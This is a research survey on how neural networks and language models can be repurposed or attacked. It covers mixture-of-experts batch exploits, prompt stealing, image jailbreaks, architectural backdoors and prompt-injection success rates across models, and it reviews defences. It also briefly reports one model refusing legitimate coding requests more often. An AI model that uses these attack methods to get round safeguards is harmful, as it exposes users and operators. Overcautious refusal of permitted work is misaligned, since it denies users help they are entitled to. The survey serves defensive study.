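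Complicated formats also cause security problems when two programs read the same input differently. Sassaman and colleagues describe a website security certificate that listed several names. One program read only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for two banks' sites, and Firefox accepted it for any site.

### Does the hypothesis apply to neural networks?

An input program can make an image classifier such as Inception V3 read digits, although by LangSec's usual standard the classifier should be one of the safest programs. Checking its input format is easier than checking a date, because every picture of the right size is valid. The network then performs a fixed sequence of calculations and always stops.

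The standard does not account for this because it relies on a parser to reject bad input before the rest of the program acts on it. In a neural network, every layer computes on the input, and nobody knows how to write a grammar that accepts all photographs and nothing else.

The hypothesis fits the finding that nobody can reprogram a purely linear model, the weakest kind. But it can't explain why AlexNet was far easier to reprogram after training on photographs than after training on Chinese digits, since the architecture was the same both times. Language models are closer to LangSec's worst case because they process their own earlier output as they generate text. The input can therefore affect how long they compute, although providers limit the length of a response.

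LangSec advises designers to give outsiders no more computational power than the job needs. This practical advice is easier to apply, and for a neural network it means asking what each design feature lets an outsider influence.

### Sharing a model with strangers

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with several parallel blocks, called experts. A small router sends each token to only a few of them, which saves computation. Mixtral-8×7B, an open language model, has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for each token. A dense model has no experts and uses all its weights for every token.

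Providers also save money by processing several users' requests together in a batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that batching can make one user's answer depend on other users' requests. Some mixture-of-experts implementations limit how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch. When an expert is full, later tokens skip it or go to another expert.

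The researchers tested this attack on Mixtral with eight requests of 12 tokens each. One request asked for 1+1, and the model's most likely answer was "2", with a probability of 25.9%. When the other seven requests filled an expert so that it couldn't process one token of this question, the most likely answer became "1". Standard Mixtral isn't vulnerable because it doesn't limit how many tokens each expert can process, so the researchers had to add a limit of 38. The attack failed once each expert could take half of the batch's 96 tokens. The researchers also assumed that the attacker controls the other seven requests, decides their order and sees the model's output scores. They call this a toy setting, and the test is stronger evidence that other requests can change a model's answer than that an attacker could exploit this in practice.

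Shared routing can also leak information. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an attack that can confirm a correct guess of another user's prompt with two queries. Recovering an unknown prompt takes many more queries and requires a local copy of the model. By the paper's formula, the work on that copy grows 256-fold with each extra layer of eight experts, so a more complex model could make this attack much harder.

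Removing the limit on each expert stops the crowding completely, but it wastes memory and computation. Hayes and colleagues found that shuffling the batch, loosening the limit or choosing experts partly at random also stopped their attack, though a better attack might still succeed. The weakness comes from how the provider runs the model, so these remedies don't make the model smaller or remove any experts.

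### Are dense models safer?

In some tests, mixture-of-experts models resist attack better than dense ones. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) found that mixture-of-experts image classifiers were more robust to adversarial examples on ImageNet than dense classifiers that use the same amount of computation. *MoE-RBench* (2024) reports that mixture-of-experts language models averaged 2.0% to 2.6% better than dense ones on adversarial test sets.

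But a mixture-of-experts model has many more weights than a dense model that uses the same computation, so these comparisons don't separate the effects of experts and size. They also measure resistance to mistakes, which may say little about resistance to repurposing, since adversarial training barely hindered reprogramming in the 2018 experiments.

*SAFEx* (2025) reports that mixture-of-experts models rely heavily on a small group of experts to refuse harmful requests. In Qwen3-MoE, disabling about 0.2% of the experts lowered the refusal rate by 22%. Disabling experts requires access to the weights, and an attacker with that access can also fine-tune a dense model to stop refusing. The stronger concern is that an attacker without the weights may be able to use unusual prompts to make the router choose different experts. *SAFEx* found that the most active experts changed when harmful requests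 were reworded to get past the model's safety training.

The same kind of architecture can help the defender. Many recent models include shared experts, which process every token whatever the router chooses. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) trained small additions to these experts to make the model refuse harmful requests more reliably. In the four models tested, the additions were 0.06% to 0.25% of the weights. The additions cut the success rate of attacks by up to 60% and lowered average performance on five ordinary benchmarks by at most 1.4%.

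When Meng and colleagues combined their method with a defence that protects the router, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time, less than a fifth of the rate with the router defence alone. An attacker who only sends prompts can't steer a token around a shared expert, but one with the weights can still edit it. *SAFEx* and *SEAL* both concern mixture-of-experts models, so neither shows whether a dense model with the same training would be more or less safe.

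### Pictures as prompts

A language model that accepts pictures gives an attacker a second way to influence it. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside the words of the prompt. These lists work much like a soft prompt, so outsiders who submit pictures partly control values that a text-only service would keep from them. An attacker with the weights can also search for an effective picture more easily than for effective text, because they can follow the gradient directly when changing pixels but not when changing words.

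In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared text and picture attacks that tried to make small open models produce toxic phrases their training discouraged. The best text attack they tested worked on Vicuna, a chat model, in 8% of cases. Picture attacks worked every time on all four image-reading systems they tried, most of which used Vicuna as their language model. The comparison favours pictures, because the text attacks could change only 30 tokens, while the picture attacks could change every pixel by any amount.

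The text attacks were also poor at finding prompts that worked. The researchers built test cases where they knew a suitable prompt existed, and the better of the two attacks found one only 11% of the time, or 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. They therefore conjectured that a stronger text attack would succeed where these had failed. Other researchers confirmed this later in 2023, when they found strings of text that made several models comply with requests they normally refused. Adding images had made the search easier, but attacks were possible without them.

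Design details mattered too. Attacks on LLaVA needed much smaller changes to the picture than attacks on the other systems. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, though the average changes they report for the others are only about three to four and a half times larger. The systems differed in vulnerability even though they all worked in broadly the same way, so the number of input types doesn't determine how exposed a model is.

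Making a model say a toxic phrase is also much easier than giving it a new task. These experiments show how much control a picture gives over one response, but they don't show that a single picture could turn a chat model into, say, a reliable reader of X-rays. The provider can leave out the image encoder if the original task doesn't need pictures, but otherwise removing it would also remove the function that customers are paying for.

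### Backdoors in the structure itself

Most backdoors are in a model's weights, so retraining from scratch removes them. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put one in the arrangement of the layers instead. An extra connection carries the input image past the trainable layers to a component that disrupts the values in a later layer when the image contains a secret pattern. This component has no weights, so training can't change it.

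The researchers added this backdoor to VGG-11, a standard image classifier. On CIFAR-10, the altered network classified 80.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 81.4% for a clean one. When the secret pattern was in the corner of each photograph, accuracy fell to 10.0%, the same as random guessing.

They then discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture to recognise 12 celebrities. Two ordinary backdoors disappeared, but the architectural one kept working. In the researchers' examples, the network identified every face with the pattern as Will Smith. However, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the network gives, and the backdoor adds a fault to the model rather than a new task.

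Complexity could make such a backdoor harder to notice. Some developers use software to design their networks, and the results can be so irregular that a person can't easily tell which connections belong there. But the backdoor needs only a few components, and a simple network can contain one. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also ran an automated search for architectures with built-in backdoors. The backdoors it found had little effect, and those that responded to realistic pictures disappeared within a few rounds of fine-tuning.

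The main defence is to inspect the architecture and reject any connection that lets the input bypass the trainable layers. Automatic detectors of such connections are hard to compare because, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark labels this kind of backdoor in detail.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a more damaging version that breaks the separation between users in a batch. It can copy one user's answer to another user, or replace that answer. A third variant made three language models repeat the user's own prompt in their output in 88% to 100% of tests at its best setting, compared with 5% to 8% without the backdoor. The attacker has to alter the architecture before the provider deploys the model. The researchers think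 the most likely attackers are third parties who convert models to other formats and share them online.

They also wrote a checker for such leaks. It labels each user's data, follows the labels through every operation in the network, and reports a possible leak if an output carries more than one user's label. Because a network's operations mostly follow a fixed order, the checker can prove that no leaks exist. In ordinary software, which may branch in too many ways, this kind of analysis can usually find only some of the leaks. This supports LangSec's claim that limited computational power makes a system easier to verify, even though the same network may be easy to reprogram.

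Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from a public collection. It proved 361 of them free of leaks between users, found leaks in 269, and did neither for the rest. Each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so a provider must check every version it deploys. Checking even the most complicated models took less than half an hour.

The leaks were an accidental effect of dynamic quantisation, which saves memory by rounding a model's internal values to 256 levels between the smallest and the largest. The affected models computed the range across a whole batch of requests. If all the values lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart. If another user's request produces a value of 10, they become about 0.043 apart, and everyone's values are rounded more coarsely. The researchers think the leaks would be difficult to exploit. Computing the range separately for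 each request would prevent them without removing any of the model's weights.

### Tools and memory

A language model with tools can do more for an attacker than a reprogrammed image classifier, which only outputs labels. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model writes a particular command, for example to search a database, send an email or execute code. An attacker who redirects such a model may therefore be able to affect other systems.

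Von Hippel and Miyazono's *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* reports figures from Maitai, a company that hosts language models and routes requests to them. About 33% of its customers' requests involved tools, and 21% asked for structured output, which is text in a fixed format for another program to read. Developers often run the tools on the same server as the rest of their application, without isolating them. The figures show how common the exposure is, but the paper reports no attacks of its own and doesn't measure how often anyone exploits it.

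LangSec applies more directly here than it does to the network itself, because the model's output becomes the input of an ordinary program with a parser. If an application runs whatever database query the model writes, anyone who can influence the model may be able to read or delete records. A developer can instead make the application accept only a small set of safe queries. Sassaman and colleagues recommended the same for queries written by people. Von Hippel and Miyazono also suggest running tools on a temporary copy of the database, so that a bad command does no lasting damage.

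A model with memory can save notes for later conversations, so a single harmful input may affect its behaviour long after the original conversation ends. Memory also adds computational power in LangSec's sense. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can handle only simple languages, but giving it unlimited memory to read and write can make it Turing-complete.

Both problems are worse because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. A web page that the model reads for a user may contain a sentence that looks like an order, and the model processes it the same way as the user's request. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that training can never guarantee a solution. It calls for decisions such as whether to use a tool or save a note to depend on what untrusted text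 means, not on how it is encoded.

Part of their proof concerns how well anyone could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal values. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both kinds produce the same distribution of values and 1 if their values never overlap. With a distance of 0.9, even a perfect detector would be wrong 5% of the time.

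The overlap is certain for single words, because "the" has the same initial representation whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, an overlap in later layers, where the values also reflect the context. They point out that a finite amount of training can't cover the infinitely many ways to encode a message. So training alone can't provide a guarantee, but it doesn't follow that every model has a flaw. For example, a useless model that refused every request would meet their requirement.

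The argument doesn't cover systems that separate trusted from untrusted text outside the model's shared calculations. A developer can process the two in separate networks, block the connections between them, or use ordinary software to restrict which tools the model may use. Each adds a component, so a safer system may be more complicated.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a design with two language models. A planner receives the user's instructions, while a second, quarantined model handles third-party material so that the planner never processes it directly. This can prevent instructions in a web page from controlling the planner. It does not protect against a user who asks for something outside the original task, because the planner takes its instructions from that user.

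## Are larger language models harder to hold to their assigned job?

Suppose a phone company puts a general-purpose language model on its website to answer billing questions, and a customer asks it to write a computer program. The model learned to code during training, so the customer doesn't need to search for an input program or choose an output mapping. The only obstacle is the company's instruction to stick to billing.

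Repurposing a general-purpose model therefore usually means getting past the rules that define its job, rather than finding a hidden function. The developer sets some of these rules through safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. The company that deploys the model sets others in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

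A jailbreak gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Prompt injection overrides the instructions of the people the model works for. According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison introduced the term "prompt injection" for applications in which a user's text overrode the operator's instructions, as the phone company's customer is trying to do. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions come from a third party, for example in an email that the model reads for its user.

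Removing a language model's safety training can leave its abilities largely intact. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 open models by briefly fine-tuning them. The models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, changed by at most four percentage points.

### Better at following whose instructions?

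A larger model might follow both its operator's rules and an attacker's instructions more reliably. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) argues, under the heading "Bigger Is Not Better!", that training teaches models to recognise and follow instructions even when these appear in text the model should treat as data. It concludes that larger models should be easier to manipulate because they are better at this. The earlier finding that learned prompts work better on larger models fits this argument, since attackers may also find these models easier to steer.

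Some early evidence supported the idea that larger models are harder to hold to their assigned job. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a test in which models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. The smallest models couldn't even copy the sentences. Performance improved with training compute up to about 10^21 arithmetic operations, then worsened as larger models began to obey the instructions they were supposed to copy.

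*Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection* (2024) found a similar decline when models had to translate sentences that contained instructions. But one worked example prevented it in the Llama 2 models. The decline also reversed in two GPT-3.5 models, and the chat versions of Llama 2, which had extra training in following instructions, mostly improved with size. The larger models in the earlier test may have learned to recognise an instruction without learning whose instructions took priority.

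### What size does with and without defensive training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of model sizes. The researchers used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, all trained on the same collection of text, and Qwen2.5 models with about 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models to sort text into two classes, such as spam and non-spam email. They then used automated attacks to add text to each input and counted how often a correct answer became wrong.

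Larger models weren't reliably better at resisting attacks. When the Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The results for Qwen2.5 also varied by task.

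These attacks only caused mistakes, but another experiment came closer to repurposing. It tested whether an attack could make Qwen2.5 chat models answer harmful questions they had previously refused. The larger models were consistently harder to break. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had received safety training. Without an attack, the smallest model refused only 56% of the harmful questions, compared with at least 98% for the largest, so its safety training had been much less effective.

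The researchers then gave the classifiers adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they needed more computation overall because each round took more.

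Larger models also kept more of their protection when the attack changed slightly after training, but no model kept its protection reliably when the attack changed a lot.

Attackers benefit from extra computation too. Howe and colleagues measured how much an attacker had to spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spent more on adversarial training. If the defender multiplies spending by D, the attacker has to multiply spending by about

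D^s,

where s is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. For the Pythia spam filters, s was below 1 at every size, so the attacker had the advantage when both sides increased their spending at the same rate.

But for the same amount of compute used in defense, a larger model took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from spam filters with at most 12 billion weights, and a new kind of attack could give attackers the advantage again.

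### The gap between attacker and target

Many attackers try to talk a model into breaking a rule, without calculating anything from its weights. Panfilov and colleagues used language models as the attackers. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, covering 29 targets, on 50 harmful requests from a standard collection. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each request, and the researchers kept the result of the best of four attack methods for each pair.

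They found that success depended on how capable the attacker was compared with the target. To measure the gap, they converted each model's MMLU-Pro score p, written as a fraction, with the formula

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This gives 0 for a score of 50% and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few points can represent a large difference in ability. The gap, δ, is the attacker's value minus the target's. The median of their fitted curves is

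logit(success rate) = 1.73·δ − 0.79.

For example, the strongest attackers in the study scored about 62%, which converts to 0.49. A target's score of 80% converts to 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. The right-hand side is then −2.34, which converts back to a success rate of 9%. The table gives the same calculation for other targets.

| Target's exam score | Gap, δ | Predicted success for an attacker scoring 62% |
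|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

The attacker succeeds 31% of the time against an equally capable target. It would need a score of about 72% to have an even chance against a target that scores 62%. If both sides improve by the same amount on this scale, the success rate doesn't change. Deploying a more capable model therefore protects a provider only until attackers get access to a better model of their own.

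Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to predict how often human attackers would succeed. They assumed a skilled human attacker would score 89.8% on the exam. By their formula, that person would succeed 49% of the time against a target scoring 85%, but only 11% of the time against one scoring 95%.

Automated attackers may keep up for longer. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, a model it built to find weaknesses in other models, broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red was specially trained for this work, so its advantage may not come from general ability. Panfilov and colleagues warn that an exam score may underestimate attackers of this kind.

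The formula is more reliable for comparing attackers than for comparing targets. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each target, using attackers of different strengths. Comparing the rows of the table assumes that all targets share one curve, and some clearly don't. The three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 were far more resistant than the shared curve predicts, and the researchers left all four out of the median. For the smallest Llama 2 model, which scored about 21% on the exam, the curve predicts that the strongest attackers would succeed about 91% of the time.

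They attribute the exceptions to safety training. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing even some harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Newer models also tend to have higher exam scores and more safety training, so safety training could partly explain the trend among targets.

### Injected instructions in frontier models

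Tests of indirect prompt injection measure whether an outsider can redirect a model that is already doing a job for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models were working as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

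Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku, the smallest. The comparison isn't quite even, because Haiku wrote out its reasoning before answering and the other two didn't. Across all the models, the link between robustness and scores on a difficult science exam was weak and could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more for robustness than its capability.

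Anthropic used a newer version of this test in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model's safety tests. The test contains 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Anthropic also ran it on the three versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a capable lower-cost model, and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

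TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection put the three in the opposite order. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of agent tests covering 19 models, also found a smaller model more robust, with attacks succeeding against GPT-5 more than three times as often as against GPT-5-Nano. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested open models, whose sizes are public, and found that attacks on the capable Qwen2.5 models succeeded more often as size rose to 7 billion weights, then slightly less often at 14 billion.

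| Family and test | Success against larger or higher-tier model | Middle model | Smaller or lower-tier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5, competition | 0.5% (Opus) | 1.0% (Sonnet) | 1.3% (Haiku) |
| GPT-5.6, Anthropic's test, 15 attempts | 20.0% (Sol) | 30.4% (Terra) | 43.9% (Luna) |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's tests | 3.77% (Sol) | 3.32% (Terra) | 2.94% (Luna) |
| GPT-5, *INFUSE* | 26.3% (GPT-5) | – | 8.4% (Nano) |
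| Qwen2.5, *Readable Before Actionable* | 42.5% (14 billion) | – | 47.0% (7 billion) |

The tests differ so much that only figures within the same row are comparable. This may explain the reversal for GPT-5.6. Anthropic chose attacks that had succeeded against several models, and these may exploit a weakness that is worse in the cheaper versions. In OpenAI's tests, all three versions were within one percentage point of each other. GPT-5-Nano's figure may be low because a weak model can fail to carry out an attacker's instructions just as it fails at ordinary tasks. The difference between the two Qwen2.5 models is small, and the researchers had to compress the larger one to fit it on their hardware.

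For the closed models, these differences are between product tiers. The tests don't list how many weights these models have, so a higher tier is only a rough guide to size.

### A newer model or a bigger one

Anthropic tested several generations and tiers of its own models. The first column in the table gives the attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts on the test also run on GPT-5.6. The other columns give the share of attempts that succeeded after attackers had refined their methods through repeated practice. All the models wrote out their reasoning first and ran without extra safeguards.

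| Model | Shared test, 15 attempts | Coding | Operating a computer | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Attacks through web pages worked about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, which belongs to a lower tier than Opus and Mythos. But Mythos 5 was more robust than Sonnet 5 when the models operated a computer by looking at the screen, so a single ranking by size can't describe both results. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 belong to the same tier, yet attacks succeeded less than one-eighth as often against Opus 5 in each of the three settings with practised attackers.

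The results for plainly harmful requests from users are also mixed. On tasks such as collecting information about private individuals, Opus 5 refused 93.8% of the time, Mythos 5 85.7%, Sonnet 5 84.7% and Opus 4.8 81.7%. Sonnet 5 refused the most malicious coding requests, at 92.4%, but it completed only 91.6% of legitimate requests in the same area, compared with more than 99% for the other three. According to Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5, the model refuses legitimate coding requests more often than its predecessor did, so some of its apparent resistance to misuse is probably a greater readiness to refuse.

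OpenAI's models have also changed quickly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one type of prompt injection worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's safety overview credits new training techniques for Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks.

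The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests since November 2023. According to the UK government, the institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the level of protection varied by company. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

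### Size or safety training?

Results conflict on whether more capable models are easier to redirect. *INFUSE* found that GPT-5 treated injected text as part of its task, which suggests that better instruction-following helps attackers, and Mythos 5's results in the browser also support this view. The results for the Claude 4.5 family, and Anthropic's results for GPT-5.6, where the most capable version was the hardest to redirect, are evidence against it. But the GPT-5 and Mythos 5 results are evidence against the opposite view, that more capable models are safer because they follow their own rules better.

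Safety training explains more of the evidence. It can account for the early Llama models that resisted much stronger attackers, and for large improvements within a single product tier. It would also explain why models of similar ability from different companies differ so much in resistance. In another example, from *Readable Before Actionable*, attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time against an 8-billion-weight Llama model and 47.0% against a Qwen2.5 model of nearly the same size, though both did the ordinary task about equally well.

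Even models built only to recognise harmful requests don't reliably improve with size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested two families of these filters, each in two sizes. ShieldGemma was right 62.4% of the time with 2 billion weights and 54.7% with 9 billion. LlamaGuard was right 59.9% of the time with 1 billion weights and 48.4% with 8 billion.

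Most of this evidence is indirect, though. Companies rarely publish how much safety training a model received, so any difference that size doesn't explain can end up being attributed to safety training. A new model in the same tier may also be larger or more capable than the one it replaces. The experiments by Howe and colleagues are more informative because they applied the same defensive training to models of many sizes. That training helped at every size, while size alone helped only on some tasks. Larger models also learned more from each round of training. Developers' safety work may therefore be more effective on a large model, even though a large model isn't safe by default.

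If training makes most of the difference, the phone company has less protection than these results might suggest. The tests mostly cover harmful requests and planted instructions, which developers work hard to make their models resist. But writing a harmless program breaks only the phone company's own rule, and the developer has trained the model to write such programs on request.

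## Can a model be restricted to its original task?

Developers can make some kinds of repurposing harder, but no single defence prevents every kind. They can avoid teaching a model an unwanted ability, or try to remove it afterwards. Providers can limit what outsiders send to the model and what they get back. If someone repurposes the model anyway, they may be legally responsible.

### Shrinking the model

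If spare capacity helps an attacker, a smaller model should be safer. Ghorbel and colleagues tried each of their networks at 14 widths, from 10% to 75% of the normal number of channels, and picked the width that best balanced accuracy on the original task against the number of weights. The choice didn't depend on the new task, so a developer can use this method without knowing what an attacker wants.

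The table gives accuracy before and after shrinking, in per cent. The attack is SnatchML, which matches outputs to stored references.

| Network and width kept | New task | Original task | Attack using logits | Attack using features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, 10% | Which of 40 people | 93.7 → 93.5 | 23.2 → 14.4 | 47.9 → 35.9 |
| Small image network, 50% | Which of 40 people | 96.7 → 94.1 | 31.9 → 28.9 | 56.4 → 52.3 |
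| MobileNet, 45% | Which of 40 people | 93.9 → 91.5 | 7.4 → 7.0 | 7.6 → 6.6 |
| ResNet-9, 10% | Viral or bacterial pneumonia | 85.3 → 85.1 | 76.4 → 54.1 | 78.7 → 75.6 |
| Small image network, 10% | Viral or bacterial pneumonia | 77.6 → 76.4 | 54.4 → 56.4 | 78.7 → 75.9 |
| MobileNet, 10% | Viral or bacterial pneumonia | 80.1 → 78.0 | 54.4 → 48.2 | 75.1 → 63.3 |

The defence worked best on ResNet-9, which lost almost no accuracy on its original tasks with roughly a hundredth of its weights. Even so, an attacker who could read its feature vectors still identified more than a third of the people, where guessing would get 2.5%. On pneumonia, shrinking ResNet-9 brought the attack using logits close to guessing but barely affected the one using features. (The paper's text gives the falls for ResNet-9's logits as 29% for faces and 38% for pneumonia. Its table implies the reverse.)

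The pneumonia result may also be largely due to luck. Ghorbel and colleagues attacked another full-size ResNet-9 through its logits and got 60.2%, 16 points below the figure in the table. Ji and colleagues dismissed shrinking the network as a defence because it reduces accuracy, but ResNet-9 evidently had more capacity than it needed. A smaller network also takes less compute to run, so a developer loses little by trying one, but it isn't a reliable defence.

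### Unlearning a named task

A developer who knows which new task to worry about can train against it directly. Ghorbel and colleagues call their version meta-unlearning. For each batch of training examples, it makes two changes to the weights, θ:

θ′ = θ − α · (gradient of the original task's error at θ)

θ ← θ + β · (gradient of the new task's error at θ′)

The first line is an ordinary training step, which lowers the error on the original task. The second changes the weights to raise the error on the new task. Ghorbel and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01, because stronger unlearning hurt performance on the original task too much. If a weight is 2.0 and the original task's gradient is 0.3, the first step lowers the weight to 1.7. If the new task's gradient at 1.7 is 5, the second step adds 0.05.

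As printed, the rule adds the 0.05 to the old value of 2.0, which would discard the first step. The models did learn their original tasks, so the experiments presumably used both steps, which gives 1.75.

The researchers tested the defence against SnatchML and against a better-equipped attacker with enough labelled examples to train a neural network for the new task. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with unlearning.

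| Original and new task | Network | Original task | Trained attacker | SnatchML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion; which of 85 people | Small image network | 94 → 67 | 84 → 12 | 29 → 33 |
| Emotion; which of 85 people | ResNet-9 | 95 → 62 | 41 → 11 | 21 → 27 |
| Gender; ethnicity | Small image network | 87 → 65 | 51 → 15 | 29 → 27 |
| Gender; ethnicity | ResNet-9 | 88 → 76 | 44 → 16 | 28 → 32 |
| Pneumonia; viral or bacterial | Small image network | 80.3 → 62.5 | 70.0 → 37.9 | 54.3 → 62.0 |
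| Pneumonia; viral or bacterial | ResNet-9 | 83.0 → 84.3 | 64.8 → 65.1 | 60.2 → 63.1 |

Unlearning often made the trained attacker much less accurate, but it also left the emotion recogniser wrong a third of the time, which few customers would accept. It did not reliably weaken SnatchML, whose accuracy rose in six of the nine comparisons (the table omits three for MobileNet).

The small network's pneumonia result suggests why. With only two types to choose between, an attacker who is right 37.9% of the time can reverse every answer and be right 62.1% of the time. The unlearning step rewards the model for wrong answers on the new task, which it can give without losing the information needed to answer correctly. SnatchML compares outputs with one another instead of using those answers, and two pictures of the same person may still produce similar outputs.

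Damage to the original task may even have helped SnatchML, since a model that is worse at recognizing emotions may be better at telling people apart. Ghorbel and colleagues didn't test this.

### Making a model hard to transfer

Another approach is to make the model fail outside its permitted use. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, trained image classifiers to be accurate on one kind of data and inaccurate on others. Training minimises

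permitted error − min(β, α · other error · distance).

The permitted error is the model's error on data it should handle, and the other error is its error on data it should fail on. The distance measures how differently the network represents the two kinds of data in its feature vectors. Raising the other error alone might change only the network's last layers, which an attacker could retrain with a few labelled examples. Including the distance makes the earlier layers treat the two kinds of data differently too. The cap, β, prevents training from lowering the total indefinitely by making the network worse on the other data without learning its original task.

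If the developer knows which data to exclude, they supply examples of it. Otherwise, a second network generates variations on the permitted pictures, some closer to the originals than others, to represent all other data. Wang and colleagues report that both methods worked on datasets of digits and photographs.

However, the method restricts a model to certain data, not to a certain task. Wang and colleagues suggest that a company could use it to stop a recommendation system trained on adults from working for teenagers. The method would do little to stop an operator who turns an emotion recogniser into a face identifier, because both tasks use the same faces. Training the model to fail on those faces would also make it fail at recognising emotions. Wang and colleagues leave task restrictions for future work.

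An attacker who has the weights can also undo the protection. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) report in *SOPHON* that fine-tuning on a few examples of the excluded data restores good performance. Their method therefore aims to make fine-tuning for a restricted task at least as hard as training a new model from scratch. No defence could do better, since an attacker with enough data can always train a new model.

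SOPHON simulates the attack. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the restricted task, for 50 rounds in the experiments, and measures the copy's error after each round. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that future copies will perform worse throughout fine-tuning. Because these adjustments can harm performance on the original task, the developer alternates them with ordinary training. Some simulations start from the whole model, and others replace its last layer with a fresh one, as a real attacker might.

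The usual measure of error is poorly suited to training a model to do badly. It has no upper limit, so its gradient doesn't shrink as the model gets worse, and training never settles. Deng and colleagues replaced it with measures whose gradients shrink as the method succeeds. One of them pushes the model towards giving every label the same probability, so that its answer is a pure guess.

Tests of SOPHON covered six architectures and seven restricted tasks, including image generation. Fine-tuning a protected model took about as much work as training from scratch, or more, across three ways of fine-tuning and five training algorithms. The protection this gives depends on the task. A digit reader takes very little work to train from scratch, so an attacker hardly needs anyone else's model. Blocking fine-tuning could put image generation out of an attacker's reach, because training a large image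 generator from scratch is expensive.

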